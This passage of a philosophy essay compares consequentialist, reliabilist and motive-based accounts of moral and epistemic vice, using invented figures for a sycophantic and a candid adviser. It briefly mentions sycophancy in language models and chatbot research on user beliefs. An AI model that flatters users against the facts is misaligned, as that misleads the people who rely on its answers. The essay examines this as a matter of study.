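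Driver also invented a case in which a cruel trait does good, which Hartman (2015) discusses at length in *Utilitarian Moral Virtue, Admiration, and Luck*. The Mutors are a species whose children live twice as long if somebody beats them at the age of exactly 5.57 years. Some Mutors have an intense desire to beat children at that age. They do it because they enjoy it, and they don't care that the children live longer. On Driver's account, their trait is a virtue.

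Driver herself finds this result counterintuitive, but she thinks we should distrust the intuition. Among humans, good intentions and good effects go together so closely that we come to think virtue requires good intentions. The Mutors also remind us of human child abusers, whose traits do terrible harm. She made this reply in 2004, before Calder's paper, but it also applies to his objection. If she is right, we can't imagine malice that does good without thinking of the ordinary harmful kind.

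She also compares the Mutors to a doctor who gives vaccinations competently but cares only about money or the esteem of colleagues. Parents would choose this doctor for their child, and Driver takes that as support for her view that a disposition can be a virtue without good intentions. Hartman replies that anyone who doubts that the Mutors have a virtue will doubt that the doctor has one, for the same reason. He adds that being useful to society isn't enough to make a trait a moral virtue, since Driver herself denies that a pleasant smell that calms every room is one.

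Driver's explanation of the intuition is plausible, but it creates a difficulty for her argument for the theory. That argument relied on our intuition about Huck Finn, who does good while believing he is doing wrong, which is also an unusual combination. If we can't trust our intuitions about unusual combinations of psychology and effects, it is unclear why we should trust the one about Huck.

Calder can also accept some of what makes Driver's theory attractive. In a note, he allows that a virtuous person may choose between virtues by asking which will have the best consequences, but denies that consequences are therefore what make them virtues. Similarly, one could say that people in Joe's world would have good reason to stop teaching their children to be generous, but that generosity could still be a virtue there.

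### Bradley's disguised comparisons

Bradley (2005), in *Virtue Consequentialism*, is sympathetic to judging traits by their effects but thinks Driver formulates the idea badly. He argues that when we call a trait a virtue, we are implicitly comparing two character traits. "Tall" is also comparative, since a tall jockey may be a short man. According to Hartman and Bronson, his test is that a trait is a virtue if and only if it produces better consequences than alternative traits in the relevant contrast class. A vice would presumably produce worse ones.

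Bradley supports this with a place he calls Horribleland, where disasters and monsters cause nearly constant suffering. A person there who devotes her life to preventing suffering may prevent a lot of it without producing anything good in itself. If a virtue has to produce more good than bad, she has no virtue, and neither does anyone else in Horribleland. But her compassion has much better results than indifference or cruelty would, so it passes Bradley's test.

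Hartman and Bronson reply that Driver can count the prevention of harm as a good effect. She seems to do so already, since she thinks chastity was once a virtue because it prevented disasters. If compassion in Horribleland still did more harm than good, even counting all the harm it prevented, they would accept that nobody there has any virtues. Many philosophers, including some followers of Aristotle, think that virtue depends partly on favorable circumstances. But Hartman and Bronson mention a problem in a note. If a person's virtues and vices determine whether she is good or bad, everyone in Horribleland would be a bad person.

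Their reply is fair to Driver, but it moves her closer to Bradley. A trait prevents harm only in comparison with what would have happened otherwise, and her claim that a trait makes a difference to what happens also depends on such a comparison. So Driver's test already seems to involve a comparison, probably with the absence of the trait, whereas Bradley compares the trait with a different one.

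The comparison also helps with traits that only prevent good. Suppose a senior architect discourages every young colleague from attempting anything ambitious. The colleagues lead the same comfortable lives as before, and no one could point to a harm. But if the architect had encouraged them, or left them alone, there would be some better buildings. On Bradley's view, preventing that good can be enough to make the trait a vice.

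Comparing traits in the actual world doesn't settle every case, though. In a world where nobody needs anything, neither helpfulness nor indifference does any good, so they tie. Bradley therefore also allows a trait's effects in non-actual circumstances to count. In some nearby worlds people do need help, and helpfulness does better there. Counting these effects can also cover a trait that no one has, such as an extreme form of benevolence, if somebody has it in a nearby world. Hartman claims this only for some such traits, because others may be missing from all the nearby worlds too.

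### Luck and nearby worlds

Hartman keeps Driver's requirement that a virtue produce more good than bad, but he counts the trait's effects in nearby worlds as well as in ours, mainly to account for luck. He borrows Duncan Pritchard's definition, on which an event is lucky if it happens in some world but not in a wide range of worlds close to it. Lucky's failure to hurt anyone is lucky in this sense, so Hartman can call Lucky's malice a vice.

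The kind business adviser could be lucky in the same way. Suppose a large factory unexpectedly opens in her town, and its workers keep every bakery she praises in business. If other flatterers in the town are equally lucky, Driver has to say that their flattery is not a vice there. Hartman can say that it is, because the factory could easily have gone elsewhere. Conversely, if a freak recession ruined clients who would otherwise have done well, Driver might have to condemn a trait that Hartman would excuse.

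Another way to reduce luck is to count only the effects the agent expects. Hartman and Bronson point out that this would make Lucky's malice a vice, since he presumably expects to hurt people. But it would also excuse the kind adviser, who expects her clients to leave happy and do well. A trait's status would then depend on what its owner believes, which is the sort of inner fact Driver wanted to do without.

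Driver's main examples against counting nearby worlds concern Sally, whose high spirits do good. In the first, Sally's mother brought her up well after narrowly escaping a speeding truck. In many nearby worlds, the truck hit her mother and Sally grew up disruptive. Driver finds it absurd to call Sally's actual high spirits a vice because of those worlds. Hartman agrees but says the example doesn't test his view. He argues that the Sally whose mother disciplined her has a different disposition from the Sally who grew up without that discipline, even if we call both dispositions "high spirits".

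In the second example, high spirits do good in our world only by a fluke, but Driver thinks Sally's are still virtuous. Hartman replies with two racehorses that have each won five races. Thunder is slow in practice and won only because the leading horses tripped every time, while Lightning is consistently fast. Anyone betting on the next race should choose Lightning, even if Lightning had won only four of the five. If we judge character in order to know whom to rely on, as Driver says, we should care about what a trait is likely to do and not just about its record. This seems right, and it means her practical argument counts against her own view.

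Hartman also objects to the way Driver divides the world into contexts. Jane Bennet, in *Pride and Prejudice*, is blind to other people's faults. This makes her pleasant company in rural England, but in Nazi Germany it would keep her from noticing terrible injustices. If we judge her traits by the context she is in, she could become a bad person by crossing a border, even if she did nothing there, because her blindness would be judged by its effects in everyone there who shares it. Hartman instead judges a trait once, by its effects everywhere it has them and in nearby possible worlds.

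Counting a trait's effects in nearby worlds only partly answers Calder. Hartman can still call malice a vice if it does good through a fluke. But the Mutors' biology isn't a fluke, so beating children prolongs their lives in nearby worlds too. Hartman concedes that the beaters' trait would be a virtue on his account as well. He also admits that his view fits awkwardly with Driver's theory of right action, on which an action's rightness depends only on its effects in the actual world. Someone who accepts that theory may have reason to keep Driver's original account of virtue.

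### Two advisers, with invented numbers

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on these choices. Suppose a sycophantic adviser and a candid one each have 1,000 conversations with clients. Each benefit counts for 1 and each harm for 3, or for 4 in a second version.

| Adviser | Benefits | Harms | Net result if each harm counts for 3 | Net result if each harm counts for 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
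| Sycophantic | 700 | 200 | +100 | −100 |
| Candid | 500 | 50 | +350 | +300 |

Sycophancy's good effects outnumber its bad ones by 700 to 200. If each bad effect counts as much as three good ones, sycophancy still does more good than bad, so it isn't a vice on Driver's test. But it does much worse than candour, so it fails a comparison of the kind Bradley proposes. If each bad effect counts as much as four good ones, sycophancy fails both tests.

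If each harm counts for *h*, the sycophantic adviser's net result is 700 − 200*h* and the candid adviser's is 500 − 50*h*. Sycophancy does more bad than good when *h* is greater than 3.5, and it does worse than candour when *h* is greater than about 1.33. Between those two values, the tests disagree. Two people could accept the same facts about the clients and reach different verdicts because one thinks losing one's savings is a little worse than the other does. Driver doesn't fully define social flourishing, so her theory doesn't settle what *h* should be.

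The comparison can also depend on whether we count total or average effects. Clients may enjoy the sycophantic adviser enough to come back more often. If that adviser has 10,000 conversations while the candid one has 1,000, and each harm counts for 3, sycophancy produces a total of +1,000 and candour only +350. But candour has the higher average per conversation, at 0.35 compared with 0.1. Hartman and Bronson recommend the average, because otherwise wit could be a better virtue than justice simply by being more common. They admit that averages can mislead too. If there were only one witty act in the whole world, and it had wonderful results, wit might have a higher average than justice. They think that counting nearby possible worlds reduces this problem, since wit probably wouldn't have such good results there.

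### The choice of baseline

A baseline is the alternative with which we compare a trait's effects. So far we have used a candid adviser as the baseline for Bradley's test, but we could instead use having no adviser. If the table's numbers measure how much better or worse clients do than they would have done alone, having no adviser scores zero by definition. Sycophancy then does better than this baseline when each harm counts for 3 and worse when each harm counts for 4, as on Driver's test.

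But the numbers might instead measure changes from the clients' situation before they asked for advice. That situation could also have changed without an adviser. If 1,000 clients would otherwise have talked to a sensible friend, with a net result of +150, a sycophantic adviser would be worse than none even when each harm counts for 3. If they would otherwise have fallen for a swindler, with a net result of −200, the same adviser would be better than none even when each harm counts for 4.

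Someone deciding whether to open an advice centre in a town without one should probably compare the centre with no advice, because they want to know whether a sycophantic adviser would be good for the town. But Bradley compares two traits, and having no adviser isn't a trait. To find out whether sycophancy is a vice on his view, we should compare a sycophantic adviser with the same adviser with a different disposition.

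We still have to choose which disposition to compare sycophancy with. Candour seems a natural alternative, but someone might prefer surliness. Suppose a surly adviser brings 300 benefits and 100 harms per 1,000 conversations, for a net result of zero when each harm counts as much as three benefits. Sycophancy looks better than that. Candour, in turn, might look poor beside the tact of an unusually gifted adviser whose net result is +600. If falling short of any better trait made something a vice, almost everyone would be vicious in almost every respect, so whether a trait counts as a vice depends heavily on what makes a contrast class "relevant".

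The comparison with candour also shows only that sycophancy is the worse of the two traits. Many people may consider an adviser who leaves clients better off overall mediocre rather than vicious. Bradley could answer that "bad" is always comparative here, as "short" is. This answer is more convincing when the better trait is easy to adopt. If an adviser could just as easily be candid, it seems reasonable to complain about the 250 points of good that clients lose, even though they gain 100. The complaint would be much harder to understand if the only alternative were surliness.

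### Which population, and which trait?

Averages can also hide differences between clients. Suppose 800 of the sycophantic adviser's 1,000 conversations are with people who also consult an accountant, and these conversations bring 640 benefits and 80 harms. The other 200 are with people who consult nobody else, and bring 60 benefits and 120 harms. If each harm counts as much as three benefits, the first group has a net gain of 400 and the second a net loss of 300. Driver's account allows us to treat these as different contexts, so sycophancy could be a vice towards isolated people and not towards the rest. Hartman's single judgement avoids the strange result that an adviser becomes worse just by moving from one client to another. But it allows the first group's gains to outweigh the second group's losses, and people who care about the isolated clients may reasonably object.

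We also have to decide whose flattery to count. On Driver's account, that could include a man's praise of his friends' watercolours as well as a business adviser's flattery of her clients. If most flattery happens among friends and is harmless, the kind adviser might not have a vice by this measure, even if her own flattery harms her clients.

Bradley discusses a similar problem with a diplomat whose honesty causes trouble at work even though honesty generally does good. He concludes that her honesty is a virtue when we consider everyone's honesty and a vice when we consider only hers. Hartman and Bronson reject this because, as virtue is ordinarily understood, people aren't virtuous or vicious strictly because of their own effects. They suggest that Driver could either let the good that honesty does elsewhere outweigh the diplomat's failures, or treat diplomacy as a separate context. For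 the adviser, these options may give opposite answers. The harmless compliments of thousands of friends could outweigh her clients' losses, but those compliments would be irrelevant if business advice were a separate context.

How we describe the trait can change the result, even for the same adviser and clients. Suppose the client's belief is true in 750 of the sycophantic adviser's conversations, which bring 650 benefits and no harms, and false in the other 250, which bring 50 benefits and 200 harms. Suppose also that each harm counts as much as three benefits. If we call the trait "agreeable", it covers all the conversations and has a net result of +100. If we call it "agrees with false claims", it covers only the 250 and has a net result of −550. The description also affects what we compare the trait with, since the obvious opposite of being agreeable is being surly, while that of agreeing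 with false claims is correcting them.

*Aesop's Fox* raises this problem for Driver with the example of mild vanity. The essay cites psychological research suggesting that people who somewhat overrate themselves tend to be happier, and that people in good moods are more helpful to others. On Driver's account, then, vanity may be a virtue. But people apparently maintain their inflated self-opinions by ignoring criticism and deciding that whatever they are bad at doesn't matter, like the fox who decided that the grapes he couldn't reach were sour. Driver could say that overrating oneself is a virtue and that the "sour grapes" habit is a separate vice. The essay objects that, without a principle for dividing traits, she could divide them in whatever way gave the answer she wanted.

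The paper suggests dividing traits according to what we can do to bring them about. It takes the evidence to show that we can't encourage the vanity without also encouraging the sour grapes, which the vanity needs to survive. It compares this to a heart drug that steadies the pulse and, for the same reason, can make people faint when they stand up quickly. Much of the research reports only correlations, so the claim that the two habits can't be separated is doubtful. But the principle seems sensible, because one reason to judge traits is to decide which ones to encourage.

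A candid adviser agrees with true claims without agreeing with false ones, but another adviser may have a single disposition to do both. If that adviser's answer follows the client's opinion whatever the facts are, the most accurate description of the disposition is "agrees with whatever the client believes". "Agrees with false claims" describes only the harmful part of it, and "agreeable" is too vague to identify what the adviser is responding to.

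Under the accurate description, the adviser seems to get credit for every true claim she agrees with, even though a candid adviser would also have agreed with much of what was true. When each harm counts for 3, the candid adviser does better over all 1,000 conversations. She also does better in the 250 where the client is wrong, because even if all 50 of her harms occurred there, her net result would be no worse than −150, compared with the other adviser's −550. The choice between the two descriptions therefore matters less when we use the candid adviser as the baseline.

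No description of a trait is best for every purpose, but some are clearly worse than others. Describing a trait as "ruins people by agreeing with them" would make it bad by definition, so there would be no need to count its effects. A good description should name what the disposition responds to and pick out something we could change without changing everything else. By that standard, "sycophancy" may be too broad for language models, since agreement and praise seem separable on the evidence Ye and colleagues cite. If a developer can remove one and keep the other, the effects of each should be counted separately.

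## When does obstructing knowledge make a trait an epistemic vice?

Philosophers who judge epistemic vices by their effects disagree about how to measure the damage, such as the false belief that the bakery client forms because of flattery.

According to Dolin, Driver holds that an intellectual virtue systematically produces mostly true beliefs and an intellectual vice systematically produces mostly false ones. Driver applies this test only to character traits, so a poor memory isn't a vice, however many mistakes it causes.

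Vice-reliabilism, as the philosopher Heather Battaly describes it, doesn't have this restriction. Any stable quality, even a faculty like memory, is a vice if it regularly has bad epistemic results. The view is the counterpart of virtue-reliabilism, on which a virtue is whatever reliably leads to true beliefs. Madison notes in *Is Open-Mindedness Truth-Conducive?* that the virtue-reliabilist Ernest Sosa thinks anything with a function has virtues, including eyes and knives. By the same reasoning, weak eyesight is a vice, and so is the forgetfulness of Cassam's insomniac. Dolin counts Battaly herself as a pluralist, who thinks bad effects, bad motives and bad judgement can each be enough to make a trait a vice.

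Cassam gives his own definition in *Vices of the Mind*, which Beatson, Joly Chock and colleagues (2019) discuss in *Exploring Epistemic Vices*. For him, an epistemic vice is a character trait, attitude or way of thinking that systematically gets in the way of gaining, keeping or sharing knowledge. It must also be "blameworthy or otherwise reprehensible".

### The parts of Cassam's definition

For Cassam, a character trait is a stable disposition to act, think and feel in particular ways. His main example is closed-mindedness. His main example of a vicious attitude is epistemic insouciance, which means not caring what the evidence supports. Wishful thinking is a vicious way of thinking, and a person can do it once without being a wishful thinker.

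Cassam also counts cognitive biases as vicious ways of thinking. For example, he describes judges who rolled loaded dice before choosing a prison sentence for a shoplifter. Judges who rolled a 9 chose eight months on average, and judges who rolled a 3 chose five. Beatson and colleagues object that biases affect most human thinking, so on this view hardly any of it is free of vice. Cassam may be willing to accept that, since he had already written in *Vice Epistemology* (2016) that our cognitive lives can never be free of vice. But according to Beatson and colleagues, he also wants virtuous thinking to be a real possibility, and it is hard to see how he can hold both views.

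Cassam gives examples of obstructed knowledge in an interview with Richard Marshall, which is titled *Vices of the Mind* like his book. In 1973, closed-minded Israeli intelligence analysts failed to gain knowledge because they ignored compelling evidence that Egypt and Syria were about to attack. Many parents knew that the MMR vaccine was safe, but lost that knowledge when false stories linking it to autism undermined their confidence. Someone might also fail to share knowledge, such as an engineer who explains a fault so contemptuously that nobody listens.

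Cassam thinks of knowledge as roughly justified true belief, so a trait can obstruct it in three ways. First, it can make someone too unsure to believe. For Cassam, believing something includes being ready to rely on it when deciding what to do, so a person who has read that Advil relieves pain but is too doubtful to take it for a headache doesn't know that it does. Second, a trait can make a person's beliefs more likely to be false. Third, it can leave true beliefs without justification, which for Cassam requires both a reliable method and reasonable grounds. Someone who believes a quack's diagnosis lacks a reliable method, and someone who believes a stranger's diagnosis for no reason lacks reasonable grounds, even if the stranger is a doctor.

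Cassam did not always define vice by its effect on knowledge. In 2016 he proposed that vicious character traits are those that "impede effective and responsible inquiry". *Vice Ontology* (Cassam 2017) already uses almost the same wording as the book. Dolin suggests that he gave up the earlier definition because it is hard to explain responsible inquiry without appealing to intellectual virtue. Defining vice in this way risks circularity. Dolin is only guessing at Cassam's reasons, but the problem is real. The newer wording also covers more people, such as an adviser who already knows that a plan will fail and keeps quiet. She isn't inquiring into anything, but she is obstructing the sharing of knowledge.

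### A dogmatist who is usually right

Dogmatism shows most clearly how Cassam's test differs from Driver's. Suppose everyone in a town learned medicine and history from excellent teachers, and now refuses to consider any objection to what they learned. Most of their beliefs are true, so on Driver's test their dogmatism isn't an intellectual vice, at least in that town. Cassam would still call it one, because he thinks people who hold beliefs dogmatically lack justification for them, and so don't have knowledge even when they are right. A vice-reliabilist could agree with either of them, depending on whether they count an unjustified true belief as a bad result.

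Cassam's verdict seems more natural, since these people would have clung just as firmly to whatever their teachers had told them. But it isn't obvious that they lack knowledge. Their teachers were reliable, so at most they lack reasonable grounds for ignoring objections. Dogmatism may even protect what they know. Madison cites an argument by Carter and Gordon that a person who starts with true beliefs will keep them by being dogmatic, while an open-minded person may lose them. Cassam discusses a similar puzzle, in which dogmatism protects people from misleading evidence, and answers that a vice has to obstruct knowledge systematically, but not every time. That is a good answer for the real world, where many dogmatists are wrong. In the imaginary town, however, dogmatism usually protects true beliefs, so his verdict there depends on his claim that dogmatism leaves those beliefs unjustified.

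Suppose a woman in the town has 100 beliefs about medicine, of which 90 are true, and she has brushed aside good objections to 50 of the true ones. She does well on Driver's test, with 90 true beliefs to 10 false. On Cassam's view, she knows at most 40 things. If she had been open-minded, she might have had only 80 true beliefs but known 75 of them. In that case, her dogmatism has left her with ten more true beliefs but at least 35 fewer pieces of knowledge. Someone who only wants correct answers from her might reasonably prefer her as she is.

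We can also see from the numbers that a test based on obstruction needs a baseline, as Bradley's does. An obstacle stops something that would otherwise have happened, so we have to ask what the woman would have known without her dogmatism. Driver's ratio doesn't need a baseline, because she can count how many of the beliefs a trait produces are true.

Cassam can also criticise people who believe too little. A very diffident man might have few beliefs about medicine, nearly all of them true. He passes Driver's test easily, but his diffidence has kept him from knowing much.

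Overconfidence is a harder case for Cassam. Beatson and colleagues describe someone who nearly always believes what her evidence supports, but with much more confidence than it warrants. Her overconfidence seems to be an epistemic vice, yet they argue that it doesn't stop her from knowing anything. Cassam could reply that knowledge requires reasonable confidence, so her overconfidence leaves her beliefs unjustified. This is plausible in extreme cases, but a man who is certain that his train leaves at 9:15, when he should be only 95% sure, presumably still knows when it leaves.

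Beatson and colleagues would widen the definition so that a vice can obstruct other epistemic goods, such as responding properly to one's evidence. The overconfident woman would then have a vice, because she doesn't respond properly to her evidence. They point out that the wider definition would also help if sceptics are right that there is very little knowledge to obstruct. But they include responsible inquiry among the possible goods, which could bring back the circularity that Dolin thinks Cassam wanted to avoid. They reply to a related worry by saying that the goods are valuable in themselves and traits are good or bad only as means to them. This reply works only if we can describe the goods without mentioning virtue or vice.

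### Whose knowledge?

Unlike a dogmatist, who mainly damages her own knowledge, a flatterer mainly misleads other people. If a trait were an epistemic vice only when it obstructed its owner's knowledge, an adviser who knew that all her clients' plans were hopeless would have no such vice, however many of them she misled. Cassam's definition includes the sharing of knowledge, so other people's knowledge must count too. In the interview with Marshall, he accuses several politicians who campaigned for Brexit of epistemic insouciance. He thinks this attitude mainly produces bullshit, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of talk that shows no concern for the truth, and it mostly harms the people who listen.

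Once the definition includes obstructing other people's knowledge, though, it may cover too much. A doctor who never discusses her patients systematically obstructs the sharing of knowledge, but discretion isn't a vice. Cassam can exclude it because he requires a vice to be blameworthy or otherwise reprehensible. He also tells Marshall that an epistemic vice is a "personal intellectual failing", which discretion isn't. But a skilled liar may have no obvious intellectual failing either, since she has to keep track of the truth to hide it. Perhaps her dishonesty is instead a moral vice that obstructs other people's knowledge. An adviser who flatters people while knowing better is in much the same position.

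The kind adviser is easier to classify if she believes her own praise. Her habit of encouraging everyone and never asking what happened next then keeps both her and her clients ignorant, so it obstructs knowledge whether we count only hers, only theirs or both.

The answer sometimes depends on which people we count. Imagine a stubborn chemist who spends twenty years defending a theory that is almost certainly wrong. He learns very little, but his colleagues have to find much better arguments to refute him, and they end up knowing more as a result. Cassam's definition doesn't specify how to weigh his loss against their gain. It also matters whether listeners believe what they hear. Flattery that nobody believes obstructs hardly anyone's knowledge, so researchers studying chatbots have to test what users believe after talking to them.

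### Open-mindedness in a deceptive world

In 1987 James Montmarquet asked us to imagine that an evil demon has secretly arranged our world so that intellectual vices are the best way to reach the truth. He thought we wouldn't conclude that these apparent vices had been virtues all along. Madison develops this objection to consequence-based accounts with Montmarquet's example of Galileo and his lazy, incurious brother Schmalileo. The demon makes Galileo's open-mindedness, insight and intellectual courage lead him to false beliefs, while Schmalileo's dogmatism, gullibility and laziness always lead him to true ones. Madison thinks it would be absurd to call Galileo vicious and his brother virtuous.

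Madison argues against virtue-reliabilism, particularly Jack Kwong's defence of it. Kwong argues that genuine open-mindedness requires watching for one's own biases and weighing the evidence, as well as being willing to listen, so he thinks it leads to truth even in unfavourable surroundings. Madison replies that these habits make beliefs rational but can't make them true. In his example, Alys asks her Welsh teacher whether any communities outside Wales speak Welsh natively. The teacher mischievously says there are none, except perhaps a few on the English border. Alys reasonably believes this, although there is a Welsh-speaking colony in Patagonia. If all her sources were like this teacher, she could think as carefully as anyone and still be wrong about almost everything.

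Linda Zagzebski tried to answer Montmarquet by saying that if we discovered that a trait such as open-mindedness didn't lead to truth, we would no longer consider it a virtue. Madison points out that this concerns only what we would believe, and we could be mistaken, for instance because of misleading evidence. He also imagines an open-minded woman who is dying when we learn that her good intellectual habits have given her false beliefs all her life. He denies that this would show she had led a life of intellectual vice.

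The objection also seems to work against Driver's test. She can't reply that only our own world matters, because in Montmarquet's story the demon has tampered with our world. She could accept the strange result, as she did with Joe, whose generosity a demon always turned to harm. But people who find her conclusion about Joe hard to accept will probably find this one no easier.

Cassam is in a better position because he can avoid both verdicts that Madison calls absurd. He can say that Schmalileo's beliefs, though true, aren't knowledge, because Schmalileo formed them carelessly and has no good reason to hold them. He can also deny that Galileo is vicious, because nobody could fairly criticise Galileo for thinking carefully.

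His reply is weaker than it looks. In the demon's world, Schmalileo's methods are perfectly reliable, so all he lacks is reasonable grounds, and after years of being right he might start to have those too. His laziness also doesn't keep him from knowledge he could gain by working harder, because if he became as careful as his brother, he would end up with false beliefs and know less. Galileo's open-mindedness certainly does obstruct his knowledge, and it avoids counting as a vice only because he doesn't deserve criticism for it. The verdict on him therefore no longer depends on the effects of his trait.

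### Trivia and valuable knowledge

Dolin takes a different kind of counterexample, an everyday one, from Crerar's thesis, *Bad Judgement* (2018), where Crerar uses it against Driver. Some people have an excessive desire for celebrity gossip or sports trivia, a kind of desire that Battaly calls epistemic self-indulgence. Trivial truths are easy to find, so these people may well acquire more true beliefs than they otherwise would. But others can reasonably criticise them if they spend all their time on trivia and neglect their health or relationships.

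Cassam can't answer this the way he answered the case of the dogmatist. As Dolin points out, a trivia collector may use reliable sources, draw sensible conclusions and change her mind when she finds she was wrong. Her beliefs are justified as well as true. She gets plenty of knowledge because of the trait we want to call a vice.

Dolin suggests that Cassam could avoid this problem by saying that a vice obstructs valuable knowledge. Suppose a woman with diabetes learns a thousand football results and never reads the leaflet about her medicine. Her hobby has added a great deal to her knowledge if we count every fact, but it is a loss if we count only knowledge that matters. The restriction also fits our judgements about flattery, because a client needs to know that her plan will fail much more than a man needs to know that his watercolours are mediocre.

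Dolin admits that he doesn't know exactly how Cassam would decide which truths are valuable. Football results are trivial to most people but essential to a sports reporter, so their value depends on the person. We could define valuable truths as the ones a responsible inquirer would look for, but that explains vice in terms of responsible inquiry again, as Cassam did in 2016. Defining them as the ones that help people live well avoids this circle, but then whether a trait is an epistemic vice depends partly on what makes a life go well, and people disagree about that at least as much as they do about vice.

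### Impatience when there is nothing to learn

Dolin argues that Cassam's account fails even with this restriction, because people can show intellectual vices when there is no knowledge to obstruct. Sometimes we can only wait for information, such as medical test results. An intellectually impatient person rages at the delay. Her anger doesn't make the results come later or stop her from understanding them when they arrive. But Dolin thinks she deserves some criticism, especially if she is angry about having to wait for something as trivial as what somebody is having for lunch.

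Dolin also describes people who lack wonder. We will never be able to answer most questions, including many about our own families, because the only people who knew the answers are dead. Some people keep wondering about them, while others stop caring because they can't find out, or even come to resent what they can't know. Dolin thinks this second attitude deserves at least some disappointment, even though it doesn't obstruct any knowledge.

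Cassam's best reply is probably to distinguish a trait from the occasions when someone displays it. Dolin himself accepts that impatience can obstruct knowledge, and impatient people presumably often give up too soon or take the first answer they find. If so, impatience systematically obstructs knowledge, and it can still be a vice when it happens to obstruct none, as in a waiting room. Driver could say the same, since she thinks a courageous woman is still courageous when a broken ankle keeps her from acting courageously.

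Whether a trait usually obstructs knowledge depends on how we divide up traits. Suppose a historian works patiently through archives for years but loses her temper whenever she can do nothing except wait. If her trait is impatience in general, it is a vice because impatience usually obstructs knowledge. If it is only anger at unavoidable delays, it may never obstruct anyone's knowledge. In *Vice Ontology*, Cassam argues that the boundaries between epistemic vices are partly a matter of choice. For example, some philosophers say that a person can be dogmatic only about a broad doctrine, while Battaly thinks that someone can be dogmatic about whether a pet is well behaved. Cassam doubts that there is a deep fact about who is right. But if we choose the boundaries, our choice can determine whether the historian has a vice, because a trait's effects depend on where we draw its boundaries.

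In her case, Cassam could reasonably say that she has a bad temper but no epistemic vice. The lack of wonder is a harder case, because it is clearly an attitude to knowledge. He might say that people who don't care about what they can't know tend to be incurious about what they can, but this is a guess about psychology and may not be true of everyone. He might do better to deny that the attitude is a vice. Dolin agrees that falling short of a virtue isn't always a vice, and a person who never wonders about her great-grandmother's love life may lack a virtue without having much wrong with her.

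### Humility that goes too far

Dolin also argues that a trait can systematically obstruct knowledge without being a vice. He imagines people who grew up with domineering know-it-alls and now try too hard to be humble. They give up their beliefs too easily and are slow to form new ones, because feeling confident reminds them of the people they don't want to resemble. He also imagines people who were brought up to believe what they were told. They try to think for themselves before they have learned how to judge evidence, and so form many unjustified beliefs. Dolin thinks that both groups need gentle guidance, and that it would be wrong to blame or criticise them.

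A vice-reliabilist can accept that these traits are vices, because on that view a vice needn't deserve criticism. But most of us wouldn't want to say that someone has a vice because she is trying, a little clumsily, not to be arrogant.

Cassam can more easily answer that his definition doesn't cover these people if they don't deserve criticism. Dolin anticipates this answer and replies that calling a trait a vice is supposed to explain why its owner deserves criticism, so we can't use the criticism to explain why the trait is a vice. If two traits obstruct knowledge equally and only one is a vice, something other than obstruction must make the difference. This is a serious problem for the claim that effects make a trait a vice. It is less of a problem if Cassam only wants to say which traits are vices, because his definition can include two conditions even if neither explains the other.

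He could also question whether immature humility obstructs knowledge. If the humble daughter of a know-it-all would otherwise have become a know-it-all herself, her humility may have helped her, since she now listens to people she would have ignored. But compared with mature humility, hers clearly obstructs knowledge. Dolin's case is strongest on that comparison, which also seems fairer because the daughter is aiming for mature humility.

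Dolin accepts that trying hard isn't always an excuse, since we may well criticise a surgeon who tries hard but keeps botching operations. But a botched operation is usually easy to see, and people find it much harder to notice that they have too few beliefs or poor reasons for them. The kind adviser falls somewhere between these cases, because she can't see her mistakes while the client is in the room but would discover them if she made a few telephone calls a year later.

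### Judging the motive instead

Dolin's examples are easier to judge if we ask what the people in them want. Trivia collectors want trivial truths too much, impatient people want answers immediately, and people without wonder don't care about what they can't know. But the immature thinkers sincerely want to think well. On a motive-based account, an intellectual vice involves something wrong with a person's desire for truth or knowledge, and this gives the verdict Dolin wants in every case. Still, he suggests that bad effects and bad motives might both be able to make a trait a vice.

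Defenders of motive-based accounts disagree about the role of effects. Croce (2020), in *Teorie dei vizi. Un'analisi critica*, contrasts Zagzebski, who requires both a bad motive and reliably bad conduct, with Montmarquet, for whom a bad motive is enough. In Croce's example, a man would never defend victims of injustice if this might harm his career, but by luck the wrongdoers always stop when they see him. Montmarquet's view counts him as a coward because of his motive, while Zagzebski's does not, because he never has occasion to act on it.

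In *Motivational approaches to intellectual vice*, Crerar (2017) considers two accounts of what is wrong with a vicious person's motives. One is that she has a bad epistemic motive, such as wanting comfortable beliefs. This leaves out Oblomov, the hero of Ivan Goncharov's novel, who is too lazy even to decide what to think about. On Crerar's reading, he is indifferent to knowledge but has no wish to be ignorant. The other account is that she lacks a good motive. This covers Oblomov but needs limits, because a tennis player on court isn't driven by a love of truth either, and nobody would call that an epistemic vice.

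Crerar thinks neither version can account for Dave, an imaginary politician from a wealthy family. Dave went to the best schools and believes that only highly educated people who argue calmly are worth listening to. When he considers a policy that would harm a marginalised group, he ignores the group's warnings and trusts his advisers, who play down the damage. He does this because he wants to know what the policy will do and thinks his advisers are the people to ask. He is closed-minded, prejudiced and a snob, but he is neither averse nor indifferent to the truth.

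A motive theorist could say that if Dave had really cared about the truth, he would have questioned his views about whom to trust. Crerar doubts that he necessarily would have, and adds that we are judging the trait Dave has now, not how he came to have it. A motive theorist could also say that Dave's immediate aim, to avoid listening to certain people, is bad. Crerar replies that motive theorists think vices are bad because of a person's deeper attitude to truth, and Dave's is fine. Cassam can count Dave's snobbery as a vice because it keeps him from learning what the policy will do.

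Cassam's own example of a well-meaning person with a vice is less convincing. His 2016 article describes Oliver, who spends his spare time reading about 9/11 and believes that government agents blew up the World Trade Center. Oliver is trying to find out what happened, but he trusts conspiracy websites and dismisses genuine experts, and Cassam blames this on vices such as gullibility. Crerar isn't sure that Oliver has a vice. If Oliver is just easily fooled, he may lack the ability to recognise a reliable source, which would be more like a lack of intelligence than a flaw of character. Dave and Oliver both mean well, and both form false beliefs because of how they choose whom to trust, but Crerar judges them differently because Dave, with his abilities and opportunities, should have known better.

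## Must a vice be something its bearer can be criticised for?

Dave's and Oliver's habits both keep them from knowing things, so obstruction alone can't explain why Crerar judges the two men differently. The difference depends on whether each man deserves criticism for his habits.

Cassam's definition requires an epistemic vice to be "blameworthy or otherwise reprehensible", so a vice must deserve criticism but need not be anybody's fault. He says in a note to *The Anatomy of Vice* that some criticism is enough, because people sometimes reserve "reprehensible" for things that deserve a lot.

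### Obstacles that deserve no criticism

Without this clause, Cassam would have trouble excluding many conditions that hardly anyone considers vices. Tanesini (2020), in *Blaming the intellectually vicious*, gives short-sightedness as an example. A short-sighted man who can't read signs or recognise faces misses out on knowledge every day. Blindness from birth keeps a person from knowing how things look, and Cassam says it would be "wildly inappropriate" to criticise anyone for it. Dolin mentions Alzheimer's disease, which can destroy more of a person's knowledge than arrogance would.

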